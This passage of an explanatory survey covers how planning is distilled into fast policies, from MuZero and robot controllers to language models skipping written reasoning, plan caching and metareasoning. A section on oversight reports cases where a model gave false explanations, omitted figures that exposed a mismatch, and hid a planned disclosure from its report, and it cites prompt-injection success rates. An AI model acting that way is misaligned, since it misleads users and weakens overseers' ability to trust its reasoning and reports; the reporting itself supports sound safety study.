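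Suppose the network gives 80% probability to a move worth 0.4 and 20% to a move worth 0.6, and c is 1. After 4 simulations, λ is 1/3 and the solution gives the better move 33%. After 100 simulations with the same value estimates, λ is about 0.098 and the better move gets 66%. The expected value rises from 0.44 for the network alone to 0.47 after 4 simulations and 0.53 after 100.

The expected value can't fall, because the network's own policy, y = p, is one of the options. It has no penalty and scores Σ p(a) q(a). The best y must score at least that much after subtracting its penalty, which is never negative. But these expected values are calculated from q, the search's estimates of how good the moves are. If those estimates are wrong, training on the search's output can make the network worse.

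Visit counts are also whole numbers, so with few simulations they only roughly approximate ȳ. If ȳ stays constant during the search, no probability is off by more than (k − 1) / (k + N). For an Atari game with 18 actions, this limit is 0.25 after 50 simulations and 0.74 after 5, which is too loose to be very useful. Grill and colleagues tested the effect of this error in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own world model. On *Ms. Pac-Man* with 5 simulations per step, replacing the visit counts with the exact solution clearly improved learning, and most of the gain came from using that solution as the training target. With about 24 or more simulations per step, the two versions reached similar scores.

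*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a plausible way of searching makes the policy worse. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A planner with time for two simulations might examine the two most probable moves and take the better one, but both are worth 0, so it earns 0.

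Their remedy is to choose the candidates at random, in a way that still respects the network's preferences. The program adds a random number g(a), drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability, and examines the n moves with the highest totals. This has the same effect as drawing n different moves according to the network's probabilities. The program then plays the candidate with the highest value of

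g(a) + log p(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function. In the example, the valuable move is among the two candidates about 49% of the time. If σ is steep enough for the values to settle the choice, the program therefore earns about 0.49 instead of 0.2.

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate never reduces the expected value, provided that q is correct. Without the σ term, that candidate would be an ordinary random draw from the network's policy. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the choice only to a move with an equal or higher value. This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so it holds on average.

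Danihelka and colleagues train the network by raising its probabilities for moves that turned out better than its average and lowering them for moves that turned out worse. They assign the average value to moves the search never visited, so the network doesn't learn to avoid a move merely because the search didn't reach it. On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while their new version, Gumbel MuZero, learned reliably with 2. When the planner needs so few simulations, the trained network can sooner save more computation than its training used.

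When there is time for more simulations, Gumbel MuZero allocates them by *sequential halving*. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, for example, it uses about 50 simulations to compare all 16, drops the worse half, and repeats this with the remaining 8, then 4, then 2. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) applies sequential halving to a different family of search methods.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on video games, puzzles, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. They found that planning helped most during learning, by computing training targets and generating experience.

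### From board games to moving bodies

A Hex player chooses from a list of moves, but a robot can set the force at each joint to any value within a range. Even with five settings per control, a simulated humanoid with 21 controls has 5²¹ (about 477 trillion) possible actions at each step. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) adapted MuZero to such problems by searching over a small random sample of actions and using those to improve the policy.

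Robot engineers more often use *model predictive control*. The controller works out the best short sequence of actions, executes the first, observes the result and plans again. Many researchers have trained networks to copy such controllers. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways of using the controller as a teacher. In plain imitation, the network learns to replace the controller because the network is faster. In *guided policy search*, the controller helps a reinforcement-learning network explore by leading it towards regions where costs are low.

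In a form of guided policy search that Levine, Finn and colleagues published in 2016, the planner also adapted to the network. The planner received the objects' positions during training, while the network had to work from camera images. The method therefore penalised the planner for choosing actions too far from the network's current ones, which favoured solutions the network could reproduce.

TD-MPC2 is a more recent base for this kind of research. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, applied it to 104 simulated control tasks with the same training settings throughout. It first encodes its observation as a list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change without reconstructing what the robot would see. The planner samples action sequences, scores them in this model, shifts its sampling towards the best and repeats. The score of a sequence of length H is

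γ^H Q(z_H, a_H) + Σ from h = 0 to H − 1 of γ^h R(z_h, a_h)

where R is the predicted reward at each step and Q is a learned value for everything after the plan ends. This is the courier's method of looking a few junctions ahead and adding a remembered value. A textbook from August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind, but lists reliability outside the laboratory as an open problem.

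TD-MPC2 also has a fast policy network, which proposes some of the sequences that the planner considers. This network is trained to choose actions with a high Q rather than to copy the planner's choices, so it isn't a habit in the strict sense used here. In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained this way can perform much worse than the planner. The two did about equally well at making a simple simulated walker run, but with a humanoid or a dog, the planner did well while the network struggled to improve. The weaker network also affects the planner, which uses Q to estimate the rewards that the network would earn after the plan ends.

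Wang and colleagues replaced this training with imitation. In their system, BMPC, the planner and the network each output a normal distribution for every control, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two. Suppose the planner's distribution for a joint's force has a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.1, while the network's has a mean of 0.4. The divergence is 2.0 if the network's spread is also 0.1 but only 0.82 if it is 0.2, so the same error adds more to the loss when the network's spread is smaller.

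The planner's choices go out of date as the network and the world model improve. Comparable methods recompute at least 99% of them at every training step, while BMPC stores the old choices and refreshes only 0.8%, yet learns at a similar rate. Across 42 tasks, BMPC needed less experience than earlier methods, especially for complicated bodies such as the humanoid and the dog.

### Trained planners in 2026

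Several systems from 2026 reduce or replace online optimisation, the repeated search for good action sequences, without copying a planner. Two of them, LePlanner and LeFlow, use the pretrained world model LeWorldModel unchanged. Both are alternatives to the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), a standard planner that samples many action sequences, keeps the best, and repeats the process with new samples near those.

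*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, also called LePlanner, that proposes a plan and then corrects it. The plan has five blocks of five actions each, and the world model predicts where they will lead. The network uses these predictions, including the remaining distance to the goal, to revise the plan three times. This takes 20 world-model predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for CEM, which tests 300 sequences of five blocks in each of 30 rounds.

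LePlanner is trained without examples of a planner's choices. Its main loss is the predicted distance to the goal, and the world model is used to calculate how changing each action would change that distance. In Amos's terms, this loss is objective-based. The system still checks the consequences of its actions when it chooses them, so it is semi-amortised and closer to a faster planner than to a habit.

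An early version revealed a problem with this loss. Bansal and colleagues had trained the network to reach the goal by the end of its five-block plan. In use, it replanned after each block, which reset the deadline, so it kept approaching the goal without arriving. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped object into position, it succeeded 52% of the time when it replanned after every block and 88% when it carried out whole plans. They then trained it to arrive as early as the recorded example had and to stay there, which raised the success rate with replanning to 94%.

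*LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) plans a route before working out the actions. One network generates 64 possible paths from the current state to the goal, in the world model's internal representation. Another infers the actions needed for each step. The world model then predicts where each set of actions would lead, and the system executes the set predicted to end nearest the goal. Both networks learn from recorded trajectories of experts or simple hand-written controllers, so LeFlow learns partly by imitation, but not from the planner it replaces.

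Its final check is important on some tasks. Removing it lowered success from 87.5% to 77.0% on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, but only from 96.5% to 94.0% on PushT.

| Task | LePlanner success | LePlanner speed-up over CEM | LeFlow success | CEM success in LeFlow's tests | LeFlow speed-up over CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms (go through a doorway) | 100% | 49× | 100% | 82.0% | 14.4× |
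| PushT | 94% | 36× | 95.2% | 89.3% | 11.4× |
| Reacher | 100% | 18× | 86.8% | 68.0% | 11.8× |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 82% | 9× | 100% | 73.3% | 4.5× |

LePlanner's figures are for replanning after every block. When it carried out all five blocks before replanning, its success rate on Cube was 92% and its speed-ups fell to between 3 and 17 times. LeFlow's and LePlanner's success rates aren't directly comparable because their tests differed. In TwoRooms, for instance, LeFlow's goals were 100 steps away and LePlanner's were 25. Each LePlanner result is also based on only 50 trials, and Bansal and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences below about eight percentage points. Their headline figure of 98% on PushT was the best of eleven sets of trials, which averaged 94.5%.

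Neither work reports how long a single decision takes. Huang and colleagues timed whole evaluations of 50 episodes, including the simulator and graphics. On PushT, this comes to about 0.35 seconds per episode for LeFlow and 4 seconds for CEM. LePlanner's speed-ups are much smaller than the 2,250-fold drop in predictions, probably because a graphics processor can evaluate many of CEM's candidates at once.

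*AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) differs from both because it does more learning when choosing an action. It starts with a learned policy and value function like those of TD-MPC2. Before each action, it makes temporary copies of these and trains them on imagined experience from the current state. By default, it imagines 3,072 steps, updates the value function 128 times and updates the policy 32 times. It then uses the improved copy of the policy to act and discards both copies. The permanent policy benefits only indirectly, from the better experience that these actions produce.

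Gao and colleagues present their results as learning curves, without timings. At the end of training, AMBI did better than TD-MPC2 at making a simulated humanoid walk and run, but TD-MPC2 did better overall on a set of robot-arm tasks. When the researchers held the value function fixed, further training of the temporary policy achieved little.

### Robots with a fast and a slow part

Some commercial robot systems have a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that moves the body. In the systems that Figure, Nvidia and Google DeepMind described in 2025, the fast part learned its movements mainly from sources other than the slow part, although the two resemble a planner and a policy trained on its choices.

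Figure's Helix, which controls humanoid robots, pairs a vision-language model that runs 7 to 9 times a second with a smaller network that sends out movements 200 times a second. The vision-language model passes the smaller network a list of numbers summarising the scene and the instruction. Figure trained the two together on about 500 hours of recordings in which people operated the robots remotely. The smaller network therefore learns to copy the operators' movements, and uses the vision-language model's output only as an input.

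Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a similar structure, with a vision-language model that runs 10 times a second and a movement network that runs 120 times a second. Nvidia also trained the two together, on a mix of robot recordings, human videos and synthetic data. Some of the synthetic examples came from simulations that adapted human demonstrations to new situations. None of these examples required the vision-language model to choose movements for the movement network to copy.

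Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics runs a large model on remote servers and a small action decoder on the robot, which together supply about 50 actions a second. The large model is a distilled version of Gemini Robotics-ER, a slower model for reasoning about space and objects, so it learned from that model's output. For movement, however, it learned mainly from thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating robots remotely. In the later Gemini Robotics 1.5, a reasoning model plans the task and gives the movement model instructions in ordinary language. The movement model carries out those instructions rather than learning to produce the plan itself.

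## How do language models turn explicit reasoning into quick answers?

A language model writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. Writing out the steps is slower but often more accurate, so researchers have tried to train models to give the considered answer immediately. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) borrow names from psychology for the two ways of answering. In *System 2* mode, the model takes a question x, generates intermediate tokens z and then gives an answer y. In *System 1* mode, it goes from x to y directly.

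Intermediate steps help because a model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Suppose someone asks a model which way the courier should turn. If it first writes down the left turn's average time, it can use that number to compare the two roads. A model that must answer "left" or "right" at once has to do the whole calculation internally or rely on what it learned from similar questions.

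### How far written reasoning resembles planning

A planner compares actions by their predicted results, but a chain of thought can follow a single line of argument and usually has no stated utility to maximise. This slow reasoning is also made up of many fast choices, because the model chooses each token with a learned policy.

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (2025) notes that a model writing from left to right can do badly when an early choice matters or the task requires looking ahead. Methods such as Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts therefore add a search, in which the model generates several possible next steps and explores more than one. Newer models can also go back over a step within the text they are writing. Some early users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model saw it get stuck reconsidering answers it had already checked, according to its *System Card* (2026).

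AlphaGo Zero's network learned from visit counts, which recorded how much the search had explored each move. A language model that learns only from final answers gets no such information about the alternatives unless the slow method happens to produce it.

### Training on final answers

Yu and colleagues used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. They ran a slow method on questions without known answers, threw away the intermediate tokens, and trained the model to give the remaining answers directly.

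The slow method makes mistakes, so they first filtered its answers for consistency. For questions with a short answer, they sampled the slow method several times and kept the majority answer, or dropped the question if there was no majority. Suppose the method gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. If an answer needs at least five of eight votes to be kept, the filter keeps the right answer 59% of the time and a wrong one about 2%. It drops the question the rest of the time, so 97% of the answers left for training are correct. But if the method gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, most of the answers that pass the filter will be wrong.

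| Task | Quick answer before training | Slow method | Quick answer after training | Tokens used by slow method | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Track a coin through several flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| Answer trivia despite a biased prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
| Judge two replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
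| Solve grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

The slow method differed between tasks. For the first two, the model rephrased the question before answering it. For trivia, it rewrote the prompt to remove the misleading opinion. To judge replies, it listed criteria, scored each reply on every criterion and combined the scores. For maths, it wrote an ordinary chain of thought.

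On three tasks the trained model beat its teacher. The filter explains part of this, since a majority vote is more reliable than a single run. Without the filter, accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5% instead of 98.0%. The model also learned from training what kind of answer the task required. When Yu and colleagues trained it on its own filtered quick answers, it reached 69.5% on the same task, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the slow method. On coin flips, training on quick answers gave no improvement, so nearly all the gain came from the slow method.

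The maths result was a complete failure. After a vote among ten samples, only 56.8% of the 7,461 training answers were correct. These errors probably contributed to the failure but are unlikely to be the main reason for it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained several models on GSM8K without intermediate steps, and these also did much worse than models trained to write the steps. Mistral 7B, for instance, got 38% of problems right without steps and 68% with them.

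### Removing the steps a few at a time

Deng and colleagues found that a model can learn to do without some written reasoning steps if training removes them gradually. They started with a model trained to write out its reasoning in full. To multiply 12 by 34, it worked out 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, then added them to get 408. It wrote every number with the last digit first, which made the digits easier to predict, so its reasoning was "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer was "8 0 4".

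They then removed tokens from the start of the reasoning. After the first removal, the model had to go from the question straight to "4 + 0 6 3", and after the sixth it had to write "8 0 4" immediately. With k tokens gone out of m, the loss is

L = −log P(y, z_{k+1}, …, z_m | x)

In the main experiments, k, the number of reasoning tokens removed, grew by 8 with each pass through the training data. Each increase changed the loss abruptly, which could make training fail. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues removed one or more extra tokens about 2% of the time, giving the model some early practice at the next stage. They also reset the training algorithm's running estimates after each increase.

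With this method, GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time without writing any steps, and did so 11 times as fast as when it wrote them. A version trained without the steps got 29% of four-digit problems right and none of the nine-digit ones. Training on written steps therefore helped even though the final model didn't write them.

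Results on GSM8K varied more:

| Model | Trained without steps | Steps removed gradually | Writes all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |

Mistral 7B kept a little under half of the advantage of writing steps, and Phi-3 hardly any of it, when they answered without them. GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to skip all the steps with eleven-digit numbers, but a version that wrote only some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

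Training took many examples and was unstable. The reasoning for a nine-digit problem is 246 tokens long, so removing all of it takes about 31 passes through 808,000 examples, or 25 million examples in total. Removing 16 tokens per pass instead of 8 made training fail on seven-digit problems. Of two runs on nine-digit problems that differed only in their random seed, only one produced a model that could multiply. Removing steps from the end also worked much worse than removing them from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the last steps are harder to internalize because they depend on all the earlier ones and leave the model little room to compute them.

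Later methods let a model do extra computation by reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes these methods by what the training checks. Coconut's training checks only the final answer, while CODI's distils the reasoning process as a whole. SIM-CoT adds a training signal for each hidden step, which makes training more stable. By 2025, two rounds of self-distillation could produce a model that did as well on GSM8K as one trained the ordinary way with written steps, while generating 92% fewer tokens. *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025) applied the idea of turning System 2 into System 1 to code generation.

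### Learning from the record of a search

The reasoning in a training example can also be a record of a search algorithm's steps. In *Beyond A⋆*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used a standard planning algorithm called A⋆ to solve mazes and Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. A⋆ keeps a list of states it could explore next and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of moves taken to reach it and estimated moves remaining. They turned the log of each search into tokens and trained a network to write the log followed by the solution.

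Networks trained on the logs did better than networks trained only on the solutions, even when the log-trained networks were smaller and had a tenth as many training examples. They reproduced logs thousands of tokens long without error for more than 90% of test mazes.

Lehnert and colleagues then trained the network to search less. They had it solve each training puzzle several times, and when it found an optimal solution with a shorter search log, they replaced the original example with the new one. Training on these shorter logs produced *Searchformer*, which solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles optimally and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A⋆. Searchformer still writes out a search before acting, so it plans faster but has not turned planning into habit.

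A related network, Dualformer, can search or answer immediately. To build it, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, randomly removed parts of the A⋆ logs during training. They used four levels of removal:

1. the records of states that A⋆ had finished exploring;
2. those records and all the costs;
3. the same, plus 30% of the remaining records;
4. the entire log.

For mazes, the training examples included the full log 45% of the time and no log 5% of the time, with the other three levels splitting the remaining 50% equally. After training, a control token sets whether the network writes a log. Without that token, the network selects whether to write one.

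| Network, tested on 30 × 30 mazes | Found an optimal path at least once in 64 tries | Average log length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on solutions only | 30.0% | none |
| Dualformer, answering immediately | 80.0% | none |
| Trained on full logs | 93.3% | 1,538 |
| Dualformer, searching first | 97.6% | 854 |
| Dualformer, choosing for itself | 96.6% | 617 |

The immediate answers improved greatly, although the network was trained to give them on only one example in twenty. As with multiplication, learning the steps seems to have helped the network answer without them. But counting a maze as solved if just one of 64 tries is optimal is a generous standard. If at least three must be optimal, the score falls to 66.0% for immediate answers, but only to 93.2% for answers after a search.

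Dualformer also failed on mazes that should have been easy. Su and colleagues trained one version on 20 × 20 mazes in which 30% to 50% of the squares were walls. When they tested it on mazes with only 10% or 20% walls, it solved none, even when it searched first. They think it failed because the descriptions of these mazes were shorter than those in training. A⋆ can easily solve emptier mazes, so the network had learned to imitate its search only on mazes like those it was trained on.

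### Larger models as teachers

Yu and colleagues trained a model on its own output, but they note that a large model's output is more often used to train a smaller one. If that output includes the reasoning, the smaller model learns to write out reasoning too. It uses less compute per token than the large model, but it still reasons before answering.

Su and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite the solutions to 7,500 competition maths problems in more detail, four times each, and trained two smaller models on the resulting 30,000 examples. Compared with training on the original solutions, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 13.3% to 19.7% when it wrote out its steps, but only from 12.6% to 13.1% when it answered directly. Mistral-7B gained 3.8 percentage points with steps and 1.1 without. Some of these gains may come from the larger number of examples. Randomly dropping reasoning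 steps during training, as in Dualformer, brought Llama-3-8B to 20.5% with steps and 13.8% without.

The practice continues in commercial models. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Opus 5 but doesn't say how much of that synthetic data contains reasoning.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Many current models can either reason explicitly or answer quickly. Anthropic lets developers turn Claude Opus 5's reasoning, which it calls *thinking*, on or off, but users of its consumer app always get the version with thinking on. Some models also have settings for how much effort to spend. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quotes results from a difficult test of changes to real software projects. Success rose from 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort,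 while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed at around 5% to 6% at every setting.

More reasoning doesn't always help. Outside users who tried Claude Opus 5 before its release found that it sometimes did worse at higher effort.

Safety results are mixed as well. Anthropic tested how easily its models fall for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards:

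| Model | Coding: thinking / no thinking | Using a computer: thinking / no thinking | Using a browser: thinking / no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 3.70 / 4.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 / 17.44 | 7.14 / 6.21 | 31.5 / 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 2.25 / 6.04 | 0.93 / 1.01 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, thinking cut successful attacks by more than half in coding but nearly doubled them in the browser. For Opus 5, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Its two coding figures correspond to about 45 and 33 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts, and all its failures at computer use came from one of 14 scenarios. A developer therefore can't assume that either mode is safer for every kind of task. Anthropic's main figures for refusing harmful requests don't show which mode is safer either, because they average results with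 and without thinking for models that offer both.

The older experiments by Yu and colleagues compare quick and reasoned answers more directly on honesty and reliability. When a prompt contained a misleading opinion, Llama-2-70B-chat was correct 51.6% of the time when it answered directly and 76.0% when it rewrote the prompt first. Without such an opinion, direct answers were slightly better, at 73.8% against 69.3%, but this test had only 50 questions. Another test measured how often a model changed its verdict on which of two replies was better when their order was swapped. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 35.5% of cases when it answered immediately and 28.2% when it reasoned first. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the figures were 56.7% and 37.7%. After Llama-2-70B-chat was trained on answers from the slow judging method, its quick verdicts changed in only 12.2% of cases, so quick answers can be more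 consistent than reasoned ones if the training answers were consistent.

### Agents that keep their plans

An agent can also save computation without changing the model, by storing a plan that worked and using it again. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, built such a system for agents that alternate between planning and acting. Each time a task comes in, the system goes through these steps:

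1. A cheap model reduces the request to a keyword. For "compute the average of all numbers listed in an external document", this might be "mean calculation".
2. The system looks for the same keyword in its store of plans.
3. If it finds one, a small model adapts the stored plan to the new task. Otherwise a large model makes a new plan.
4. Another model carries out the plan, and the planning model checks whether the task is complete or needs another round.
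5. If a new plan succeeds, the system removes names, numbers and other details, and stores the rest under the keyword.

Across the tests, this method reduced costs by 50.31% on average and kept 96.61% of the accuracy of always using the large planner. In a latency test with 100 financial questions, total time fell by 27.28%, from about 20 seconds per question to 14. On GAIA, a varied set of tasks for AI assistants, cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell only from 37.58% to 36.97%. Using the small planner throughout would have cost $3.16 but lowered accuracy to 19.39%.

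The main risk is reusing a plan for a task it doesn't fit. Theo-Agent avoided this by deriving the conditions of each rule from a proof, whereas a shared keyword guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues required an exact match for this reason. When they also accepted keywords that were merely similar, the system reused more plans and saved more money but made more mistakes:

| Keywords must be | Share of tasks with a reused plan | Cost | Accuracy |
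|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| More than 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| More than 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Even exact matching may lose some accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that reused plans did about as well as new ones, but accuracy on the financial questions fell from 92% when the system could store only one plan to 85.5% when it could store 100. With only one stored plan, the system reused plans for 2% of the questions. If new plans were right 92% of the time in both cases, the drop implies that reused plans were right only about 78% of the time. There were so few questions that chance could account for part of the drop.

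Reuse also depends on tasks recurring. Many GAIA tasks were so specific that the system rarely found a matching plan at the start, and most of its savings came when it had to replan partway through. The store starts empty, and each new entry takes about four seconds to create. If no plan is ever reused, this extra work adds about 1.3% to the cost. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning the store off when it finds too few matches, much as PRODIGY discarded rules that took more time to use than they saved.

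Accuracy and cost also depend on what the system stores. When Zhang and colleagues kept complete records of past tasks instead of short plans, accuracy on the financial questions fell to 72.0% and the cost rose to $1.99, because the small planner handled long, unedited records poorly.

*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a memory of more general lessons that an agent draws from both its successes and its failures. The lessons steer later attempts in promising directions and reduce repeated exploration, while the variety of attempts gives the agent more to learn from. The memory only biases later search, so the agent still has to reason about what to do.

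### What an overseer can no longer read

When a model stops writing out its reasoning, anyone checking it loses a record of how it reached its answer. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. They suggest examining the model's internal activity with *probes*, small programs trained to detect particular information there, or letting users choose between a fast answer and a readable one. A partly trained model, such as the one for eleven-digit multiplication, still writes out some steps. But training removes the earliest steps first, so only the last ones remain, and a mistake made earlier may no longer be visible.

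In Anthropic's review of Claude Opus 5's training, automated tools examined about 1.5 million episodes and found cases in which the model's recorded reasoning didn't match its final answer. In one, a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube, the model privately reasoned that B is the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent when folded, though it had never done that analysis.

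Anthropic found a similar case while monitoring its own internal use of the model. The model calculated a company's working capital as 3,300, which wasn't among the answer options. It then picked 3,600 and decided to leave out a figure that would have shown the mismatch.

A reader who saw only the replies would have had little reason to suspect either answer. Training quick answers on a slow mode's output could make such problems harder to detect. Yu and colleagues discard the reasoning before training, and their filter checks only whether answers agree, so a guess of B passes if the model makes it every time. When the training target also includes the explanation given to the user and that explanation is false, the model learns to repeat it, and the reasoning that contradicted it is gone.

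Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the record is incomplete. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 audited expenses and noticed that it might count the same receipt twice. In its written reasoning, it planned to mention the overlap, but it left this out of its report. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words suggested that the model was also considering whether a grader would care, although neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned a grader.

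The UK AI Security Institute tested how often models' reasoning and output disagreed when they had to continue work that was already undermining safety research. The rate was 1.6% for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has since found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. This ability gives an overseer less reason to trust the reasoning text. Training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning could add to the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on the chain of thought.

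Stored plans are easier to inspect because they remain in ordinary language. However, Zhang and colleagues' system filters out the lengthy reasoning behind a plan before storing it, so a reviewer can read what the agent will do the next time the keyword comes up, but not why the large planner chose it.

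## How does the agent decide whether to plan or to act on habit?

An agent that keeps its planner alongside its habits has to choose between them at every decision. Zhang and colleagues' system chooses by looking up a keyword, but most situations don't come with one. Researchers call the problem of deciding how much to compute before acting *metareasoning*.

### The value of a computation

The standard approach compares the likely gain from planning with the value of the time it takes. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson adapted it from information value theory and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs. Russell and Wefald developed it into a general theory, set out in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991).

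Let μ(a) be the agent's current estimate of the utility of action a, and μ′(a) its estimate after some computation c. The value of the computation is

VOC(c) = E[ max over a of μ′(a) ] − max over a of μ(a) − cost(c)

The value of a computation is the expected value of the best action after it, minus the expected value of the best action now, minus a penalty for the time it takes. The first term is an average because the agent doesn't yet know what the result will be.

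Suppose the habitual action is worth 10 and the agent currently estimates that an alternative is worth 9. Without planning, it should act on habit. Planning would show that the alternative is worth either 13 or 5, with equal chance. If it is worth 13, the agent switches and gains 3. If it is worth 5, the agent keeps to its habit and gains nothing. Planning therefore gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average, and is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than that.

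Planning has no value if it can't change the action. For example, if the alternative could be worth either 9.9 or 5 but the habitual action is worth more than both, the agent would keep to its habit however uncertain it was about the alternative's value.

An agent can't calculate this value exactly without more planning. The example assumed a 50% chance of finding a 13, but a real agent would have to estimate that chance. If it already knew what the planner would find, it wouldn't need to plan. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) similarly points out that an agent that deliberates only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well make the change immediately.

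The value of one computation also depends on the computations that could follow it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the full problem of choosing computations as a separate decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are computations, plus one action that ends the thinking and has the agent act. Solving this problem exactly can take longer than the planning it is supposed to save.

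A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will do at most one more computation. Hay and colleagues note that this makes it stop too early. Suppose the habitual action is worth 10 and the alternative's estimate is 8. One simulation would move that estimate to 9.5 or 6.5 with equal chance, and a second would move 9.5 to 11 or back to 8, again with equal chance. The first simulation can't change the choice, so the one-step rule gives it no value. But an agent that continues after a good first result reaches 11 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.25. It runs 1.5 simulations on average, so planning is worthwhile if the penalty for each simulation is less than about 0.17.

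Hay and colleagues also proved that an ideal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the value lost by running each computation. In the first example, if planning consisted of small steps that each reduced the value by 0.1, the agent should average no more than 15 steps. A single decision can still take more if the evidence keeps cancelling out.

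The one-step rule can work well even though its assumption is false. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that the assumption fails in general, but its Othello program soundly beat a standard search that examined many more positions. A refined version in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) won six of eight games against a standard search to depth 6, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Russell had partly compiled the metareasoning too, since the program used statistics on earlier Othello positions to predict what each step would find and looked up parts of the calculation in tables prepared in advance.

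### Trusting the more certain system

Theo-Agent planned when none of its rules applied. It could check this because every rule listed its conditions. A neural network produces an action for any input, however strange, so an agent that uses one for its habits needs another way to tell when they are unreliable.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that animals choose between planning and habit by comparing how uncertain each system's estimates are. In its model, a planner searches a tree of consequences, and a habitual system stores values learned from reward. Both estimate the value of each action and the variance of that estimate, and the model uses the estimate with the lower variance. This variance reflects how little the agent knows about an action's value, not how random the reward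 is. If the agent knows precisely that an action is rewarded half the time, the action's value is certain.

The planner's estimates are more certain at first because it makes better use of limited experience. One new fact about where the food is immediately changes its estimate for every action that leads there, whereas the habitual system needs repeated trips to update its estimates for the earlier actions. But the planner has to take shortcuts, and the model assumes that each step of search adds some error. Suppose the variance of the planner's estimate is 0.010 plus 0.004 per step, and the variance of the habitual system's has settled at 0.020. The planner's estimate is then more certain for a reward two steps away, where its variance is 0.018, but less certain for one three steps away, where its variance is 0.022.

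In simulations, habit came to control lever pressing after long training, while the planner kept control of the last action before the food. The planner also kept control when the animal could press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, because each stored value was then based on less experience. Rats show the same pattern, although Daw and colleagues call the evidence on the last action before the food less persuasive.

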